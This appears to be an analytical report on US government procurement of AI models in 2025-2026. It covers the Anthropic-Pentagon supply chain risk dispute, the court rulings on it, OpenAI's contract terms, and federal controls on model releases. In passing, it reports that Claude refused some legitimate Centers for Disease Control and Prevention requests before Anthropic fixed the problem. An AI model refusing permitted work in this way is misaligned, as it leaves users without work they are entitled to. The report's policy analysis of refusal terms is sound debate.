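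In a document obtained by The Intercept, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the text was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. The records are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but they don't settle whether OpenAI agreed to supply one.

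### Almost free for civilian agencies

Developers took a different approach with civilian agencies, offering their models at nominal prices. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents.

Suppose a developer gives an agency's 10,000 staff a free year of a subscription that normally costs $20 a month per person. The developer gives up $2.4 million in list-price sales, but at Anthropic's ratio of nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of serving costs, serving the agency costs only about $340,000. If a quarter of the staff keep their accounts at full price in the second year, the developer receives $600,000, which covers its serving costs for both years. The deal is less favorable when chips are short, because free users then take capacity that paying customers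 would have bought.

The discount gets agency staff used to one product. They build their routines around it and may ask for it again when the agency has a proper budget. The developer also gains a government customer it can mention to cautious buyers. It gains little training data, because the GSA's October rules forbid contractors to train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it.

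All four developers made almost the same offer, so none gained much of a price advantage. A discount also doesn't protect a developer from political decisions. The government removed Anthropic from the schedule after its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, so whatever Anthropic had spent on winning over civil servants lost much of its value.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models, open to about 3 million military and civilian staff. The office that built it took the name Superintelligence Office in November (UA.News, *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*). The site opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, and all three are cleared for Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).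 The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until the dispute.

Most military work is unclassified, routine and full of documents, in fields such as personnel, logistics and contracting, according to a person familiar with uses at OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). GenAI.mil had 1 million users after two months and 1.7 million, or about 57% of Pentagon staff, by the summer. In late September, a senior official reported more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The weekly figure is much stronger evidence of regular use, because the earlier counts included anyone who had ever logged in. ChatGPT's arrival may have increased use, though commanders were also pressing their staff to use AI.

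BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some early users liked the site for memos and slides but doubted that it offered more than an ordinary office chatbot. One defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The Pentagon responds that having several suppliers on one site prevents dependence on any one of them.

Even so, Google was the only provider on the site for nearly nine months. By July staff had created more than 100,000 custom AI agents there, according to Edwards (2026). They must have built nearly all of these on Gemini, the only model then available, and would have to rebuild or at least retest them to move to ChatGPT. Early accreditation therefore made it harder for users to leave Google, which was also the aim of the near-free offers.

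### Separate agreements for classified networks

Classified work runs on separate networks and needs separate agreements. Claude was one of the few models available on those networks, mostly through Maven, a targeting and intelligence system from the software company Palantir. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon looked for more suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Some of the companies already had contracts, and others had only agreed to sign one. The Pentagon did not disclose the sums.

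Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model. Like Nvidia's Nemotron models, it appealed because of its openness. The Pentagon can inspect and alter an open model and run it without asking the developer, so the developer has very little power to withdraw it. A closed model may be better at the task, but its developer keeps some control over it.

Google's agreement with the Pentagon prompted more than 600 employees, many of them at Google DeepMind, to write to the company's chief executive asking him to refuse classified work. They argued that Google would not know if the military used Gemini to cause serious harm. Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

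### The any lawful use clause

Developers normally sell access under a usage policy that lists prohibited uses, and they can cut off a customer who breaks it. An "any lawful use" clause lets a government customer use the model for any legal purpose, even one the policy forbids.

Suppose a developer's policy bans tracking people through location data bought from brokers, but an agency's lawyers conclude that such tracking is legal. Under ordinary terms, the agency would be in breach if it went ahead, and the developer could suspend its account. If a clause gives the contract precedence over the policy, the agency may proceed. The model might still refuse if it has learned to reject such requests, so some government contracts also address refusals.

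In a January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He wanted models whose usage policies could not limit lawful military work. There is a serious case for this. Congress and the courts already restrict what the military may do, and elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer for its decisions. An officer planning an operation also needs to know that the software will work when it is needed. With eight suppliers, the military might otherwise face eight sets of rules that the companies could rewrite. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which Anthropic denied.

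Developers worry that the law does not cover everything AI makes possible. Amodei has argued that it leaves loopholes, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals*. For example, an agency could lawfully buy scattered records about millions of people, too many for human staff to read, and have a model read them all. Developers also can't easily see what happens on a classified network. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer supports the developers' worry, but it also shows that a usage policy achieves little if nobody can check whether the customer follows it. Both sides accept that the military must obey the law, but they disagree about whether current law is enough, and Congress has not passed a new one.

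Contracts that permit "all lawful purposes" can still differ a great deal. OpenAI's February agreement uses that phrase, but the model runs only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's contract also denies it any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Control of the filters probably matters more in practice than the lawful-use wording, because filters act on each request, while a contract term matters only after someone notices a breach.

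The GSA tried to extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. Its March 2026 draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of their suppliers' policies. Contractors objected, and the GSA dropped both provisions in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The version it issued in September still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). But it requires contractors to tell the government within seven days of any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

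| Agreement or rule | Licence for any lawful purpose | Control of safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and OpenAI, February 2026 | Yes | OpenAI |
| Pentagon and Google, April 2026 | Yes | Google, which must help adjust them on request |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Supplier's own policies could not justify a refusal |
| GSA rules in force since October 2026 | No, removed in June | Supplier, which must report weaker guardrails |

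### How much money is involved

Government contracts bring in a tiny share of the leading developers' revenue. A $200 million contract equals about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion. These percentages overstate the contract's share, because $200 million is a ceiling and OpenAI's agreement runs for two years. Spread evenly over that period, the contract would bring in at most $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

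The contracts were a somewhat larger share of revenue when the developers signed them. At the end of 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion, so $100 million a year would have been about 1.1% of it. The classified agreements could be worth more, and Pentagon spending on AI may grow, but government revenue would have to increase many times over before losing it would seriously harm either company directly.

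### Why small contracts still matter

The government influences which models its contractors choose. When a company sells a federal department document software built on another developer's model, the GSA's rules can also apply to that developer if it handles government data. The simplest course for the software company is to use a model the government already accepts for all its customers. Government contractors are a far larger market than the agencies' own subscriptions, so a developer that loses approval can lose much more than the value of its government contract.

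When a service gains FedRAMP security authorisation at one agency's request, other agencies can rely on it without repeating all the checks, and a state government or a bank may treat it as a sign of good security. The authorisation is weak evidence that the model is safe in other ways, since FedRAMP examines how a service protects data.

Suppliers may also influence the rules. The July 2025 agreements gave four developers a formal way to comment on military AI strategy, which their competitors lacked. But companies don't need a contract to have influence. In the summer, Nvidia told the GSA that obligations should follow the data rather than whoever made the model, and the September rules moved in that direction. The GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft and also seems to have adopted an idea from a law professor.

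Finally, a developer may want good relations with officials who can help or harm the rest of its business. In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, to advise on national security (Business Standard, *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*). Keeping good relations also means meeting the government's conditions. A June presidential memo allows national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims (MeriTalk, *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*). It also bars companies from altering models in military use without prior approval (Chen, 2026, *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world' into the military's hands*). In October the Pentagon issued contract templates for checking that models are truthful and ideologically neutral (Harper, 2026,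 *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A developer that depends on federal goodwill has to keep up with the current administration's definition of neutrality.

### States and other countries

California, Anthropic's home state, has a discounted deal for Claude. When the federal government removed Anthropic from the GSA schedule, a state that bought only through the schedule would have lost access, but a state with its own agreement can keep buying. State agreements give some protection to a developer in conflict with Washington, and a state government may even welcome the chance to show it disagrees with the White House.

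Some governments outside the United States prefer a domestic supplier. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris-based developer, whose models will run on infrastructure in France. This gives the ministry more control over its data and protects it from an American decision to cut off supply, though Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones. The preference has limits, as OpenAI also supports cyber-defence work in France, Germany and Poland.

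South Korea uses both domestic and foreign suppliers. Its government has funded Korean companies, including LG and SK Telecom, to develop national models. Reflection has taken part in a government-supported project to build models for the Korean market, according to TechSpot. A smaller American developer may find it easier to help another country build its own model than to persuade that country to depend on a finished one.

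The United States also prefers domestic suppliers. The GSA's October rules direct contractors to use, as far as possible, systems that Americans develop and operate, and the March draft would have banned foreign AI components. If other governments adopted similar rules, American developers would lose sales abroad however well they performed or behaved. Close ties to the Pentagon could make this worse, since a foreign ministry might reasonably wonder whether its supplier would follow the Pentagon's instructions in a crisis.

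## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is the only leading American developer that has publicly refused the Pentagon's contract terms. The government responded by designating it a supply chain risk under two different laws. These formal findings let an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' work. A court in California struck down one designation in August 2026, but a court in Washington upheld the other in September. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

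### From satisfied customer to ultimatum

For most of two years the Pentagon seemed happy with Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, and Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

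In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would first have to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include similar wording, which left his negotiators little room for an exception.

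Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he said Claude was not reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. A more reliable model might remove that objection, but the one about surveillance mostly concerns the law. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

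By then, Amodei had published an essay calling for firm limits on both uses, and Hegseth had said publicly that the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". They met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

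Anthropic refused the demand on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that he could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The orders of 27 February

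Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

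Taken literally, Hegseth's order could have destroyed Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, and they also supply much of Anthropic's computing power and bring in nearly half of its revenue.

Civilian agencies began complying within hours. The GSA suspended Claude, the government's personnel office blocked it, and State Department officials gave instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury followed on Monday.

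Most of the paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter the next day. On 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by early September. The order also covered contractors' work for the department.

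On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. The email is hard to reconcile with the memo Michael wrote two days earlier, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### The two laws

Hegseth used two laws that sound alike. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that enemies could hide malicious code in the Pentagon's computer systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers risks from "any person", while section 3252 requires the risk to come from "an adversary", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

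| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared act | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Court that reviewed it | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review it |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | Two of three judges upheld the designation on 25 September |

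Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits, both filed on 9 March, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under the 2018 Act. Lin suspended the orders before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, weighing financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war, with Iran, had begun within days of the dispute.

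### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin found that Congress meant section 3252 to cover covert acts such as sabotage and hacking. She saw no connection between such acts and what Anthropic had done, which was to state its limits openly in a contract negotiation.

Lin also found little evidence of danger. Michael's memo relied mainly on the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before they install it. The government offered no evidence against this and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many of the Pentagon's other technology suppliers could do the same.

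The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Congress was entitled to an explanation of why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's letters to its committees did not include one.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo was strong evidence, because he wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording them as a security risk. She also held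 that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed its claims against several agencies that had taken no relevant action. She also made clear that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude at any time.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. They read "manipulate" to include any change a supplier makes to how its product works. Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*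 (2026).

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch but considered this irrelevant, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic decides how to train them. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might therefore "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. A buyer has to trust the company that trained a model if nobody can fully inspect it.

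Two incidents supported the majority's view, though neither is strong evidence. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. According to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the government identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop it.

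The majority held that the Pentagon's need to act quickly allowed it to exclude Anthropic first and hear its response afterwards. The company received the supporting documents on 19 March, submitted a response, and learned in June that Hegseth had not changed his mind. The majority also found no First Amendment violation because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

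Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant the law to apply to a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Party alone doesn't explain the split. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush, a Republican, nominated Henderson to the D.C. Circuit.

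### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from the different wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. A company can manipulate its own product without being an adversary, so both rulings on the definitions could be right.

The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, because the reason for Hegseth's action is a question of fact under either law. Lin considered the formal designation together with the posts of 27 February, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics and "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal decision under the 2018 Act. But both courts relied on Michael's memo.

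Each reading has some support. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term, which supports the majority. But Lin's account better fits the memo, which listed Anthropic's press statements among the things that raised the risk. A supplier about to sabotage its own software would be unlikely to announce its objections in advance, so it is hard to see what those statements had to do with security.

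### What has happened since

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360.

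Appeals courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) gives this one a better chance than most, because the issues are new, one judge dissented and the California ruling points the other way. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) goes further and predicts a rehearing, since the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

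A more recent case suggests the opposite, but it is a poor guide to Anthropic's chances. At the start of December, the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations, according to *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* (Lotshaw, 2026). The case is a weak comparison because four of the judges said that new disclosures by the government had made the facts behind that ruling out of date. Anthropic's request was still pending in late November, and the designation stays in force while the company waits.

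### OpenAI's agreement of the same weekend

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth announced their orders. The next day, OpenAI published part of the contract along with its three limits on use. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Two of these sound the same as the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business.

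The contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational needs and established safety rules. The original text on surveillance mainly required compliance with existing law and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that this might still permit a lot of surveillance, and many ChatGPT users deleted the app. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the rushed deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

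On 2 March OpenAI announced additions it had agreed with the Pentagon. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement before using OpenAI's services.

These additions bring OpenAI much closer to Anthropic's position, because they rule out deliberate surveillance through purchased records, which current law may allow. But because of the word "intentionally", the new clause doesn't cover accidental collection, and Amodei had also worried that Claude would gather more about Americans than its user intended.

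The two companies differ more on weapons. Anthropic wanted a flat ban on lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If the Pentagon decided that a certain drone could attack enemy radar without a person approving each strike, Anthropic's terms would still forbid using Claude to run it. Whether OpenAI's models could run it would depend on whether any rule still required human control. OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies would not weaken the contract because it refers to the current ones. But the published clauses give a date only for the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

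OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards than on contract wording. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own filters and involves staff with security clearance. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which the agreement does not provide. That is true of a drone that has to work without a connection, but a drone with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

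Anthropic was much less able than OpenAI to enforce its terms. Lin's order describes Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the system could not block anything. This supports OpenAI's claim that other developers relied mainly on usage policies. Although Anthropic's written terms were stricter, OpenAI is better able to detect a breach. No public evidence shows how well OpenAI's filters work in a classified setting.

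The D.C. Circuit's reasoning seems to apply to OpenAI at least as well as to Anthropic. OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain tasks, keeps what it calls "full discretion" over its safety systems, and can change them while the Pentagon is using the model. If only the supplier's actions matter, OpenAI has more control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The practical difference is that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation and asked officials to offer every developer the same terms.

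### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument for its "any lawful use" rule is that commanders need dependable software and elected officials should decide how to use it. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a 4 December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. No military could accept that arrangement if a missile attack left only a few minutes to respond. Lin found nothing else in the record to suggest that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions, so the claim rests largely on Michael's account.

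The Pentagon also had a reason to do more than let its contract lapse. Contractors had built Claude into products that the military uses, so the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic and still depended on Claude. An exclusion that covers subcontractors solves this problem. But Michael did not give this reason in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already seem to offer ways to handle risky subcontractors.

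Anthropic's best argument is that declining to sell a product for certain purposes is normal, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The Pentagon had several other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The designation went much further than ending the relationship, since it labeled an American company a security risk and barred other firms from using its product in their military work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the D.C. Circuit's reading would also cover a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection.

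A practical argument also supports Anthropic. The Pentagon needs suppliers to admit what their products cannot do safely, and a supplier that saw Anthropic punished may well keep its doubts about autonomous weapons to itself. Employees of several AI companies told Lin's court that the punishment would discourage open professional debate about the technology's dangers.

Despite the insults, Anthropic and the Pentagon both accept that the military makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and Lin agreed. They disagree about whether the Pentagon may also keep Claude out of its contractors' work. The government had almost no case for the sweeping order of 27 February, and it conceded in court that no law allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. It has a more reasonable case for excluding Claude from military systems, where an unexpected refusal could lead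 to deaths, though it produced no example of Claude Gov failing during an operation.

### What it meant for contractors

Contractors had to respond before the rules were clear. Trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and uncertainty about products that already contained work done with Claude. Law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with questions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence.

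To calm its customers, Anthropic argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The current legal position is roughly the same. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

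Even this narrower rule is awkward to follow. Contractors whose agreements include the standard clauses on the 2018 Act may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. An aerospace company would have to remove Claude from the software it writes for a missile. Its use of Claude for a civilian airliner should be unaffected, but company-wide payroll is harder to classify, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says administrative uses will need case-by-case assessment. Some firms will find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to separate these activities, so Anthropic probably loses some customers that the designation doesn't legally cover.

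The rulings also sent contractors conflicting signals. After Lin's decision, a legal commentary published by Mondaq said that the designation was no longer in effect and that contractors could reconsider models they had chosen under pressure. But the designation under the 2018 Act had remained in effect, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it 29 days after Lin ruled. Companies that had already paid to remove Claude therefore had little reason to pay more to restore it.

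### Anthropic's claimed losses

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This is the company's own estimate, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out, and no court has awarded damages. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal about 9% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year.

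The actual loss is probably smaller, because the estimate assumed that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors, whereas the surviving designation concerns work for the Pentagon. The government cited Anthropic's rapid growth as a sign that the company had suffered little. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended much of the ban since March, so the growth doesn't show what the full ban would have done.

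A shortage of chips would also have reduced the financial damage. In the spring Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it could almost immediately give other customers the chips that defence customers stopped using. The same loss would have hurt a company with idle capacity much more. The harm to Anthropic's reputation among cautious buyers is harder to measure and may last longer.

### Military use that continued

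After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is weak evidence about Hegseth's sincerity, because he had allowed six months for the change, and removing a tool from working systems during a war could be more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

The government's interest in Mythos is hard to reconcile with its distrust of Anthropic. Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available outside the company, and on 17 April Amodei held what the company called productive talks with the White House. News reports said that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin asked why the government would want to work on sensitive projects with a company that it considered a likely saboteur, and the government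 submitted no evidence to explain this. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and fix software flaws, which suggests that officials found the model too useful to give up despite their view of Anthropic.

By 20 November, Michael had said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That list is longer than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been describing older terms that Anthropic had offered to drop.

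### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company also warns more generally of political backlash against its positions on AI safety. Even if a win in court removed the designation, the officials who imposed it could still choose other suppliers or create other difficulties for the company.

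The day after the listing, Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Anthropic's shares had peaked at $115.10 on their first day and closed at $97.17. They fell to about $87 before trading opened that morning, close to the $83 offer price. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that it was perhaps "not the day to be on CNBC". The interview may have added to the fall, which had begun the day before. Two weeks later the shares were 45% above the offer price, although the designation was still in force.

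## Government control over model releases

Before June 2026, the US government had never stopped a developer from selling a frontier model to the public, though it could refuse to buy one itself. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company had to switch them off worldwide. Two weeks later, officials were approving which customers could try OpenAI's new model.

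### From testing to a request for early access

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it under agreements since 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The testing was voluntary, and Congress has never given CAISI permanent legal standing.

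Anthropic's Mythos Preview, offered only to selected organisations, prompted the White House to consider stricter controls on model releases. A draft executive order in May asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June asked developers to share models at most 30 days before release.

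The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

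The 30 days for government review come before trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later spent 13 days with partners before general release. A model that went through the full review and then a partner stage of that length would reach ordinary customers about six weeks after it was ready.

### The export control directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group doing defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required a licence before foreign persons could be given access to the technology. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

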